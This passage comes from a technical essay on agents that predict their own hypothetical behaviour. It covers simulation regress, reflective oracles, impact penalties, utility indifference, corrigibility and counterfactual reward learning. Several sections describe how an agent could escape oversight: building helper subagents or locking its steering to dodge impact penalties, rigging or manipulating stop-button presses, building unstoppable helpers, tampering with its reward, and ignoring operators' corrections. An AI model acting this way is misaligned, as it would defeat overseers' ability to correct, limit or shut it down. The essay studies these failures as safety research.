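If A(R) doesn't use A(U), there is no loop. The robot finishes running A(R) and then chooses its own route. If A(R) takes 1,000 steps and the rest of A(U) takes 500, the whole calculation takes 1,500.

Now suppose that A(U) runs A(R), and A(R) runs A(U).

1. If A(U) finishes, it takes some number of steps, n.
2. Those steps include a complete run of A(R) and at least one step to start it, so A(R) takes fewer than n.
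3. A(R) in turn includes a complete run of A(U), so A(U) takes fewer steps than A(R).
4. A(U) therefore takes fewer than n steps, although it takes exactly n.

If the agent and its hypothetical version each need the result of the other's calculation first, neither calculation ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the same regress between players who run each other's programs. Its comic example is Vizzini in *The Princess Bride*, who tries to work out which cup Westley poisoned by predicting what Westley will think Vizzini thinks about Westley.

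A faster computer would not help, because the calculation never ends. But this rules out only direct simulation. The two FairBots described earlier reach a decision by searching for proofs about each other, with the help of Löb's theorem. Whether a consistent answer exists depends on the goals.

### Two gates

Suppose the robot can leave the garden by a left or a right gate, and both are equally fast and harmless. The designers don't want the penalty to change the robot's behaviour needlessly, so they add 1 point to U for using the gate that the unpenalised counterpart would use. They also want to spread the wear on the gates, so they add 1 point to R for using the gate that the penalised robot would not use. The table gives the robot's bonus first and the counterpart's second.

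| | Counterpart goes left | Counterpart goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Robot goes right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both would go left, the counterpart does better by switching to the right. The robot then does better by following it to the right. But then the counterpart does better by going back to the left, and the robot by following it again. In each of the four possible pairs of actions, one of them does better by switching, so no pair of definite actions is consistent.

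They can also choose at random. Let p be the probability that the robot goes left, and q the probability that the counterpart does. The robot's expected payoff is q from going left and 1 − q from going right. If q were above 1/2, the robot would always go left, so the counterpart would always go right, and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, both directions would be reversed, and q would be 1. So q must be 1/2. If p were anything but 1/2, the counterpart would always use the same gate, and q would not be 1/2. The only consistent answer is for each to go left half the time.

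Game theorists call this game Matching Pennies, and they call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game to show that even with unlimited computing power, two deterministic machines that know each other's source code can't both predict the other correctly and act on the prediction. The paper cites the economist Ken Binmore, who observed in 1987 that a machine can predict the players of a game perfectly only if it isn't one of them.

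The robot's question therefore has a definite answer, "left with probability 1/2", but an operator can't use it to decide which gate to watch. The answer depends on both agents predicting each other correctly. When q is 1/2, the two gates are worth the same to the robot, so its goal gives it no reason to randomise evenly. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to play an equilibrium. For example, if an opponent at rock, paper, scissors usually picks rock, a player might sensibly pick paper. Similarly, if records showed that unpenalised robots went left 60% of the time, the penalised robot should always go left.

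### Several consistent answers

Now suppose the designers change R so that the counterpart also gains 1 point by matching. It is consistent for both to go left, and also for both to go right. It is also consistent for each to choose evenly at random, since neither gate is better if the other agent does the same. Each then earns only 1/2 on average. If an operator asks which gate the robot would use under R, "left", "right" and "either, with equal probability" could each be a correct answer.

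Settling this requires a convention, like the one about which side of the road to drive on, and the robot can't derive one from the goals or the garden. A tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because if the counterpart would go right, going right is worth 1 to the robot and going left is worth 0, so there is no tie. Preferring the answers with the highest scores rules out the random one but leaves the other two.

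### Limiting what a goal can mention

Some loops arise from how designers write goals. In Hudson's work, the state that a reward function evaluates includes the agent's goal, so a reward function can take reward functions, including itself, as inputs. Hudson offers two ways to prevent infinite recursion.

One way to avoid the loop is to have the reward function take the physical form of a goal as input, such as the goal's text in the robot's memory or a list of its parameters. A goal could then penalise the robot for storing a goal longer than 1,000 characters. This can be checked by counting characters, without working out what the stored goal rewards. The loop would return if the goal rewarded the robot for doing whatever a machine running the stored text would do.

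The other way is to arrange goals in layers. Goals in the bottom layer depend only on the environment. Goals in the next layer can also depend on which goal the agent has, but a "grounding function" first replaces that goal with one from the bottom layer, so no goal can be an input to itself. Designers can add any finite number of layers.

At the gates, both bonuses refer to the other goal, so both goals belong in the upper layer. Suppose the grounding function removes the bonuses, and robots without bonuses go left by default. The penalised robot then copies a simplified counterpart and goes left. The counterpart avoids the gate that a simplified penalised robot would use, so it goes right. Both answers are definite, and each takes only one extra run. But the penalised robot does not match the counterpart that actually has goal R, so it would score 0 under the original version of its goal.

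Two policies can depend on each other even if neither goal mentions the other, for example when engineers are going to restore a deleted penalty. Hudson's joint definition of the optimal policies covers that case and amounts to requiring an equilibrium. His policies can be random, so the definition can include the even split at the gates. In the matching variant, all three answers would satisfy it. A joint definition can be used to check whether a proposed set of answers is consistent, but it doesn't provide a way to find a consistent set or a reason to choose one over the others.

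### An oracle that can answer questions about its own users

Fallenstein and colleagues provide a way for agents to consult each other's choices without simulating each other. Their *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that computer programs can query. A query consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a threshold t. The oracle O obeys two rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than t, then O(M, t) = 1.
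- If M returns 1 with probability less than t, then O(M, t) = 0.

If the probability is exactly t, the oracle may answer at random. M can consult the oracle, so an oracle that only determined whether ordinary programs halt would not be enough. It could not in general predict programs that consult it.

The hardest case seems to be a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let x be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". The program then returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, which would make 1 − x equal to 0. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, which would make 1 − x equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x is 1/2. The program returns 1 half the time,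 and the oracle breaks neither rule because neither applies at exactly 1/2.

To use the oracle, the robot writes a small program that returns 1 with probability

(value of left − value of right + 1) / 2,

where the values lie between 0 and 1. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when left is better. The robot asks the oracle whether it does and goes left if the answer is 1. At the gates, the formula comes to (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q for the robot and 1 − p for the counterpart. So the robot is asking whether the counterpart goes left more than half the time, and the counterpart is asking whether the robot goes right more than half the time. Each makes one query and stops. The only answers that obey the rules are random ones with even odds, so the oracle supplies the randomness that the goals themselves gave no reason for.

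Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The matching variant therefore has one oracle that sends both agents left, another that sends both right, and a third that makes both choose at random. The robot's question has one answer once someone chooses an oracle, but the choice of oracle determines which answer it is.

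The proof that such oracles exist doesn't show how to build one. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate some of them as closely as one likes, but can't determine how close its approximation is at any point. They also use a reflective oracle to construct an agent that is uncertain of its own strategy and predicts its later actions instead of planning them. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded Bayesian agents also rely on reflective oracles.

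Everyone in the game has to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate players, but more sensible for one agent predicting itself. This is encouraging for the delivery robot, whose counterpart runs the same routine A. If A includes the oracle, changing the goal leaves the oracle and whatever convention it embodies unchanged.

### Stopping the regress at random

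A practical program can avoid the endless loop by sometimes skipping the simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but this chain eventually ends with a run that cooperates without simulating. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten runs on average.

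The robot and its counterpart could do the same at the gates. Each goes left without further thought with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other and chooses the gate that earns its bonus. Their probabilities of going left then satisfy

p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p).

With ε = 0.1, the robot goes left about 55% of the time and the counterpart about 50%. With ε = 0.01, both figures are within one percentage point of 50%. The answer is definite and computable, but only nearly consistent, because a counterpart that knew about the robot's slight bias would always go right. In the matching variant, both always go left because that is their default when they don't simulate, so the default serves as a convention.

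The simple method may never finish with three or more agents. For example, if a robot has three possible goals and each refers to the other two, then with ε = 0.1, each run starts an average of 1.8 new ones. Cooper and colleagues fix this with a shared list of random numbers. Each program reads from the list how many more rounds of simulation it may start, then passes on a shortened list, so the number of rounds left falls each time until it reaches zero.

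### The counterpart the robot can afford

Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps for each decision and needs them all. Its counterpart is the same routine with a different goal, so it also needs 1,000 steps, and the robot can't run it and still have time to choose. The robot could limit the counterpart to 500 steps, but it would then be predicting a weaker counterpart than the one it meant to predict.

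If that counterpart simulates the robot with 250 steps, and so on, the budget runs out within ten halvings. This ends the regress, but the result may depend on where it ends. The next table shows what each agent does at the gates if it goes left when it has too few steps to run a simulation, and otherwise responds to a version of the other agent that has one fewer level of simulation.

| Levels of simulation | Robot | Counterpart |
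|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | left |
| 1 | left | right |
| 2 | right | right |
| 3 | right | left |
| 4 | left | left |

From there the pattern repeats. More computing power only moves the agents further around the cycle of four pairs, none of which is stable. In the matching variant, both agents go left at every level, so limited computing power does no harm.

The limit on speed applies to other methods of prediction too. Suppose a method could predict any decider's yes-or-no answer as quickly as the decider reaches it. Someone could then build a decider that applies the method to itself and gives the opposite answer, and the prediction would be wrong. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) uses a similar argument to prove that any general technique for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders do. Shortcuts are still possible in particular cases. If an R-maximiser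 always takes the fastest route, the robot can find that route by comparing delivery times, without running the counterpart.

### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes *extended environments*, in which the environment runs the simulation instead of the agent. Rewards can depend on what the agent would do in a situation it is not in, which the environment determines by running a copy of the agent.

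In one example, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns. It gains 1 point if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it doesn't. On the other 75% of turns, its action makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent with the same history, except that the copy sees a button. The agent loses 1 point if the copy pushes the button and gains 1 if it doesn't. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages −0.25 + 0.75 = +0.5.

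Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms on this task for 100,000 steps, five times each.

| Agent | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Never pushes | +0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 |
| PPO | −0.242 |
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| Always pushes | −0.5 |

All four agents did worse than one that tossed a coin. When there was a button, pushing it earned more than leaving it alone, so they learned to push. On turns without a button, nothing they did then affected the reward, so they couldn't learn by ordinary trial and error that their habit of pushing was lowering it. An agent that asked "What would I do if there were a button here?" could have found the connection. It would have to compare whole policies, though, because trying to predict its reward by running the environment's program would start the regress again.

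A theorem from *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) helps explain the two results for Q-learning and DQN, which learn a value for each action and favour the highest. The paper studies environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. It calls a policy *ratifiable* if it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. The policy of never pushing is not ratifiable, because an agent known to have it would still gain by pushing a button in front of it. Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners cannot converge to a policy that is not ratifiable. A ratifiable policy always exists, but in some environments these learners normally can't converge to one either, so they never settle on a policy.

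A later agent does better in a related problem. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built this agent to judge each policy by the worst result its hypotheses allow. In Newcomb's problem, it learned to take only the closed box.

The button example changes what the agent sees, and Newcomb's problem depends on a prediction of the agent's actual policy. Neither changes the agent's goal. Another environment designed by Alexander and colleagues rewards the agent for acting as a copy of itself with half the learning rate would. A third rewards it for acting as if all its past rewards had been 0. To check this, the environment trains a copy of the agent on its real observations and actions, with every reward set to 0.

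Alexander and colleagues improved two algorithms' scores in these last two environments, which they had combined with a pole-balancing game. They made each agent check whether its recorded history contained only actions it would have taken. If the history contained any other action, the agent repeated its first action forever. Real histories always pass this check, so the agent's actual behaviour does not change. But the simulated copy often fails it and then repeats a single action, which is easy to match. The agents scored better because their hypothetical behaviour had become simpler, so the result isn't good evidence that they had learned to predict anything complicated about themselves.

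The environment that trains a copy on zeros comes closest to the delivery robot's question. If that environment trained the copy on R instead, it would reward a robot with goal U for correctly working out what the robot would do next if the same actions had earned it different rewards.

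## When the agent is rewarded according to its own hypothetical behaviour

Alexander and colleagues rewarded agents for matching hypothetical copies of themselves, and some agents scored better because their copies had become easier to match. Any reward that depends on an agent's hypothetical behaviour carries the same risk, because the agent can gain by changing what it would do in the hypothetical case. Designers have still used such rewards, mainly to limit side effects and to keep agents from resisting correction.

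### Abilities the agent will not use

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals it doesn't have. Turner and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals R₁, R₂ and so on, and the penalty for taking action a in situation s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_Ri(s, a) − Q_Ri(s, ∅)|.

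The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Q_Ri(s, a) is the most reward, measured by goal Rᵢ and discounted for delay, that the agent could collect if it took action a and then pursued only Rᵢ.

Suppose the delivery robot's makers replace the old damage measure with this penalty and choose two auxiliary goals, picking flowers and reaching the pond.

| | Do nothing | Path | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
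| Could then earn by picking flowers | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Could then earn by reaching the pond | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| R minus penalty | 0 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 10 − 9 = 1 |

The robot takes the path, although neither auxiliary goal is about damage. On the shortcut, it would lose 7 points for ruining the flowers and 2 more for getting closer to the pond, because gains in ability are penalised as well as losses. An agent that suddenly became better at pursuing almost any goal would have gained power, which designers may want to discourage too.

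The published version divides the penalty by the agent's total ability after doing nothing, here 8 + 5 = 13, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The robot then prefers the path over the shortcut if λ is above 39/7, or about 5.6.

Turner and colleagues hoped an agent that kept its ability to pursue many goals would also keep its ability to pursue the right one, which the designers had failed to write down. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls it surprising that the method produced cautious, effective behaviour even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. *Be Considerate* (2021) reports that a single auxiliary goal, computed by a neural network, worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated test environment.

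The figures in the table describe the most the robot could achieve under each goal, not what its own routine would achieve. This distinction is less clear in practice when a learned estimate replaces the true maximum, as in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). If the robot has learned flower-picking badly, its measured ability is already low, and trampling the flowers barely reduces it.

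### Compared with what?

AUP also needs a baseline, the hypothetical course of events with which it compares the agent's conduct. Researchers have mainly used three.

| Baseline | The robot compares the present with | A problem it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the garden when the delivery began | The robot pays for changes that other people make |
| Inaction | the garden as it would be if the robot had done nothing since the start | The robot gains by undoing its own good work |
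| Stepwise inaction | the garden as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot has no reason to clean up after itself |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop a gardener from cutting the roses, because cutting them would lower its ability to pick flowers. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the gardener would have cut the roses even if the robot had done nothing. But suppose the robot's job is to bring a seedling in from the frost. The seedling would have died without the robot, so its survival counts as a side effect. Once the robot has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the seedling back outside.

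The stepwise baseline avoids this because the seedling is already indoors, so putting it out would be a new change. However, the simplest version looks only one turn ahead. If the robot opens a gate and rabbits arrive ten minutes later, the penalty doesn't include them. Designers therefore added *rollouts*, which simulate both courses of events for a while, with the robot doing nothing further, before comparing them. The robot is now penalised for the rabbits when it opens the gate. But the open gate then becomes the default, so closing it afterwards would count as another change.

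### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that an agent can escape all three baselines, at least partly, by building another agent. Armstrong's robot lives in a gridworld and earns its reward by reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which the robot has no interest in doing. The robot starts eight moves from the red button. If reaching that button is worth a reward of 1, and each move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, the robot's ability to pursue the auxiliary goal is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

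The short corridor to the blue button passes beside the red one, where this ability would rise to 0.9. A long corridor stays at least eight squares from the red button. With the inaction baseline and a heavy penalty on gains in ability, the robot takes the long corridor. Using the starting state as the baseline gives the same result, because nothing happens in this world unless the robot acts.

But the parts of a second robot are near the start. If the first robot assembles them and sends this helper down the short corridor, the helper soon stands one move from the red button. The first robot is still eight moves away, so its ability remains 0.43 and the penalty is zero. The helper reaches the blue button and the first robot collects the reward.

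An obvious repair is to count the helper's abilities too, but that requires a general definition of a helper, which Armstrong thinks may be impossible. For example, the first robot could have rolled a boulder down the corridor instead. It is unclear what it would mean for the boulder to decide to turn towards the red button, and a helper with a fixed program may be no more able to turn than the boulder.

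For this to work, the first robot has to give up some control over the helper. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south", the first robot's best plan for reaching the red button would be to shout, and its ability would jump to 0.9. The helper is also constrained. If the only route to the blue button crossed the red one, the first robot could expect the red reward just by waiting, and the penalty would rise as the helper approached. So the helper only has to avoid pressing the red button, whereas the penalty discourages the first robot from even becoming able to press it.

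A penalty on lost ability requires a more obedient helper. If the first robot gives away its own legs because no others are available, it can't reach the red button by itself, so the helper must be ready to go there on command. If the penalty covers gains as well as losses, the helper must obey but take exactly eight turns. Armstrong's most extreme design puts the first robot in a box inside a much more powerful one, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

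The stepwise baseline is easier to defeat. The first robot builds its helper without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely, and attaches the legs last. At every stage, the first robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so it incurs no penalty. After that, the first robot does nothing, which is also the baseline action, so its penalty remains zero.

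Rollouts make this harder. If they assume a policy other than doing nothing, the robot can program the helper to protect the robot's measured ability while it follows that policy, and to act freely once it does anything else. The helper then behaves well only in the hypothetical case. If the rollouts assume that the robot does nothing, and it really does nothing, the helper can't tell the hypothetical case from the real one and never becomes completely free.

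The answer to the hypothetical question stays correct throughout. If the first robot wanted to reach the red button, it would need eight moves. But its own ability no longer indicates how much its plan influences the world.

### Locking the steering

A robot can do something similar without a helper if it can lock its steering so that it can't turn while walking. It can then use the short corridor itself, because even right beside the red button, it couldn't turn to step on the button. Without the lock, its ability there would be 0.90 − 0.43 = 0.47 higher than at the start. The robot would give up some reward to have the lock fitted, as long as it gave up less than the penalty it avoided.

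The lock restricts only the hypothetical robot that pursues the auxiliary goal. The actual robot never meant to visit the red button, so the lock doesn't stop it from doing anything it wants to do. Armstrong therefore objects more generally that if a penalty depends on what an agent could do later, the agent can reduce the penalty by limiting its own future options.

One technical reply is that ordinary reward-maximisers are time-consistent: they don't give up reward to restrict their own later choices. If the model of the world records whether the steering is locked, AUP gives an ordinary reward for each situation and the inconsistency disappears. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* accepts the mathematics but finds the reply unhelpful, because the robot still wants to put its future self in a situation where some actions are impossible in practice, even though it no longer wants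 to change that future self's decisions.

### How far the replies succeed

A defender of AUP answered the helper objection in the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. The defender saw little point in testing helpers against the simple stepwise baseline without rollouts, because that baseline misses every delayed effect. With rollouts, building the helper in the example avoids a penalty because the auxiliary goal rewards only the first robot for reaching the red button, and the helper never goes there. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that any active helper would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed. The rollout would leave that state only if somebody built a helper, so building one would incur a penalty.

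Armstrong replied that the designer would still have to identify helpers. The defender answered that identifying the starting state is enough. I think the defender is right, but Armstrong's other reply is stronger. Designers want the robot to do something useful, so they must set λ low enough for some useful plan to be worth its penalty. Building a helper may be the useful plan with the smallest penalty, since the robot is penalised once for building it and then does nothing. The defender accepted that the penalties have to be compared, and was arguing only that building a helper carries some penalty.

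The defender also conceded that rollouts have a fault that gives the agent a reason to build a helper. On a winding road, a car that does nothing will crash, so a car that turns its wheel to stay on the road is penalised at every bend. The agent can avoid these repeated penalties by building a helper and then doing nothing.

A different kind of penalty is harder to avoid by using a helper. It compares the expected values of many facts about the world with what they would have been if nobody had switched the robot on, regardless of what the robot could do. The penalty is the same whether the robot or a helper changes those facts. The robot also can't alter this baseline by locking its steering, because nothing it does now affects what would have happened without it. The drawback is that the robot again has a reason to put the seedling back out in the frost.

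#### Impact penalties for language-model agents

These arguments about AUP are now several years old, and impact penalties are not the main protection against side effects in language-model agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects by testing finished models. Some tests replace an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that risky actions do no harm. There are also systems that guard an agent while it runs, for example by blocking actions that would be hard to reverse.

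Some of this work still uses AUP's formula. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the agent's abilities in the formula with scores from a panel of weaker overseers, and adjust λ after each decision to keep harm near a chosen rate. In their software-engineering test, a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to insert security flaws got flawed code deployed in 55.0% of tasks and solved 29.0%. With a target harm rate of 5%, it got flawed code deployed in 5.0% and solved 14.3%. An agent in this system can't lower its penalty by locking its own steering, because the scores come from the overseers, but it may still find flaws that they miss.

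### Paying an agent for what it gives up

Designers have also used hypotheticals to make an agent accept being stopped. As Hudson's shutdown example showed, an agent will resist being stopped if the reward for it is too small and try to get itself stopped if the reward is too large. A reward exactly equal to what the agent would give up if someone pressed its stop button works only until the agent's prospects change.

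Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examine a method called *utility indifference*, which recalculates the payment for every action. Let U_N be the agent's normal goal and U_S a goal that rewards shutting down. The combined goal is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does.

The correction f(a) depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = E(U_N | not pressed; a) − E(U_S | pressed; a).

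The first part gives the agent what it would expect to get if nobody pressed the button, and the second subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same total either way, so it won't give up any U_N to change the chance of a press. When someone presses the button, it shuts down. Hudson's corrigibility transformation similarly gives an agent the reward it could have got by refusing an update.

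Soares and colleagues show that before the button is pressed, such an agent behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press it. This can lead to strange plans. Suppose U_N gives 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. But the agent could build a mechanical arm that presses the stop button whenever the coin lands tails. Then if the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent builds the arm because doing so raises E(U_N | not pressed) to 10.

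The arm has no effect on the coin. It only ensures that the button is pressed whenever the news is bad, and the agent's calculation leaves out cases where the button is pressed. The same incentive could lead an agent to manipulate people. If the programmers would press the button on hearing something that U_N counts as good news, the agent has a reason to persuade them not to. An agent that can't reach the button may plan to do something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people will press the button.

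Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help. E(U_N | not pressed) depends on how the coin landed in cases where nobody pressed the button. One could instead use the U_N the agent would have got if the coin had landed as it actually did and nobody had pressed the button. This is 10 after heads and 0 after tails, so the average is 5 with or without the arm, and the agent gains nothing by building it.

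Another fault seems harder to repair. Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to make the helpers it builds obey the stop button. Building helpers that can't be stopped loses value under U_S, but the correction makes up the loss, so the agent won't give up even a tiny amount of U_N to keep them under control.

#### Keeping a change of goal neutral

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply a similar correction to a planned change of goal. At the moment of change, the agent receives the most it could have expected under its old goal, minus what it expects under the new one. Suppose engineers are about to delete the delivery robot's penalty before one last trip. The robot would have earned 6 with goal U and will earn 10 with goal R. The correction is 6 − 10 = −4, so the robot ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. It would get the same by keeping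 the penalty, so it has no reason to resist the engineers.

The robot also has no reason to protect the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting this term. They suggest subtracting slightly less of the new goal's value, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the term.

### Events the agent cannot rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A fair coin landing heads is unriggable, but a press of the stop button is not if the agent can build an arm to press it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that giving an agent a constant reward whenever an unriggable event happens makes it act as if that event were impossible.

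The main example is a robot at a concert. At the door, it gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the people are old enough, and judging by appearance is right two-thirds of the time. The robot loses 1 point each time it asks for ID. A person also checks 1% of customers, and the robot loses 1 point if the check finds that it made a mistake. At the bar, the robot gains 1 point for serving a customer with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving a customer without one.

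If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it expects about 0.50 points per customer. If it gives one to everybody, it expects 0.99, because it can then serve almost everybody. The robot was supposed to use the wristbands to decide whom to serve, but it also controls who gets one.

The *policy counterfactual* replaces the question "Does this customer have a wristband?" with "Would this customer have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID?" The robot can work this out without following that policy, which would be a poor one because each check loses it a point. The answer depends on the customer's age, which the robot can't change. A customer who looks too young has a one-in-three chance of being old enough, so serving that customer is worth about 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Giving the customer a wristband doesn't improve this figure. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that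 the robot will give wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are old enough.

The default policy is also fixed in advance, so the robot can work out the policy's results without starting the regress between an agent and its counterpart.

But wristbands now matter only as evidence of age, so people can no longer use them to instruct the robot. Armstrong and O'Rourke have another method for cases where people need to control the robot. It counts the reward for serving only when a person has checked the customer's ID. The robot can't influence which customers are checked and usually doesn't know who they are, so it treats each customer as someone who may have been checked.

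### Learning a goal without choosing it

The same problem arises when an agent has to learn its goal from people while it works. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with instructions in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what that reward is. An agent told to maximise whatever reward is written there in an hour's time can write its own. An agent told to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour if the agent had never been switched on can, like the first, only find out what that reward is. It can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

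They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment alone determine which goal is correct, so that the agent can only discover it. This is a stronger condition than being unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program is supposed to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse its goal, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a White victory is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. The program still reverses its goal, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

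In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues develop the third envelope into an agent with a *counterfactual reward function*. The agent works out what reward function people would have given it if it had followed a simple, safe policy chosen by its designers. It then chooses its real actions to maximise that function.

One example is a gridworld with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. The user corrects this if the agent visits. The agent can also change its reward function by stepping on two tiles, and an ordinary agent uses them to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects everything. An agent with a counterfactual reward function is instead rewarded according to what would have happened under a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying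 there. If it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds and gains nothing by stepping on the tiles.

Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent has no reason to influence its actual reward function except to learn more about the counterfactual one. Learning more is usually good, but they warn that an agent might interrogate its user by force. The agent also needs to predict how people would have responded to the safe policy, which can take a lot of computation.

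#### Asking a parent

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small gridworld, where an agent asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker gets 10 points for reaching a pile of money, and a doctor gets 1 point for reaching a stethoscope. The agent loses 0.1 points each turn. The father is one square away and the mother is two squares away. The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks, and until it asks, it values each career at half weight. The counterfactual agent adopts the career the mother would have named if it had gone straight to her. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and trained each agent 1,000 times in each situation.

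| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Score by its own standard | True score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
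| Parents always agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent has learned to expect that answer. Asking would make the money worthless to it, so it takes the money without asking and counts its reward as half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move. By the correct measure, it has earned nothing and used up a turn. The counterfactual agent uses the same knowledge to go straight to the stethoscope.

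In the first row, the standard agent makes a trip to hear an answer it can already predict, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. Going straight for the money would have been better whichever career was correct.

The third row is weaker evidence. The standard agent loses there partly because the researchers decided that the mother was right, which the counterfactual agent also assumes. If they had trusted the father instead, asking him would have been the right choice. The second row doesn't depend on that decision, since both parents would say the same thing.

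The counterfactual agent succeeds because it can't change what its mother would have said. Armstrong's robot could lower its measured ability by locking its steering, and the agent with the stop button could raise its compensation by building an arm. The hypothetical question has a definite answer in all three cases, but that answer works as a standard for judging the agent only if the agent can't change it.

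But a standard that the agent can't influence may also be hard for people to change. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with a counterfactual reward function may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the delivery robot's safe policy is to stay in its shed. The operator sees the robot heading for the tulips and tells it to value them more. If the robot had stayed in its shed, the operator would have had no reason to say this, so the robot carries on through the tulips.

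## How well people and language models predict themselves under other conditions

An agent with a counterfactual reward function has to predict correctly what would have happened if it had behaved differently. Psychologists have tested how well people make similar predictions, and machine-learning researchers have begun to test language models. To score a prediction, researchers have to bring about the condition it concerns, for example by waiting until someone who has just eaten is hungry again, or by hiding a fact from a model. The results can therefore show whether an agent finds an answer that exists, but not whether there is an answer when nobody can bring about the condition, as when a program would have to return something other than what it does return.

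### Choosing next week's snack

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered people at workplaces in Amsterdam free snacks that would arrive a week later. They could choose fruit or less healthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps. Some people chose late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and others chose just after lunch. The delivery was also set for one of these two times, which gave four groups of 50. When the snacks arrived, everyone could choose again.

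The people whose snack would arrive just after lunch would all have eaten by then, so their appetite when they first chose should have made no difference. But those who were hungry when they chose picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who had just eaten. People also took their future appetite into account, so they partly adjusted for the change.

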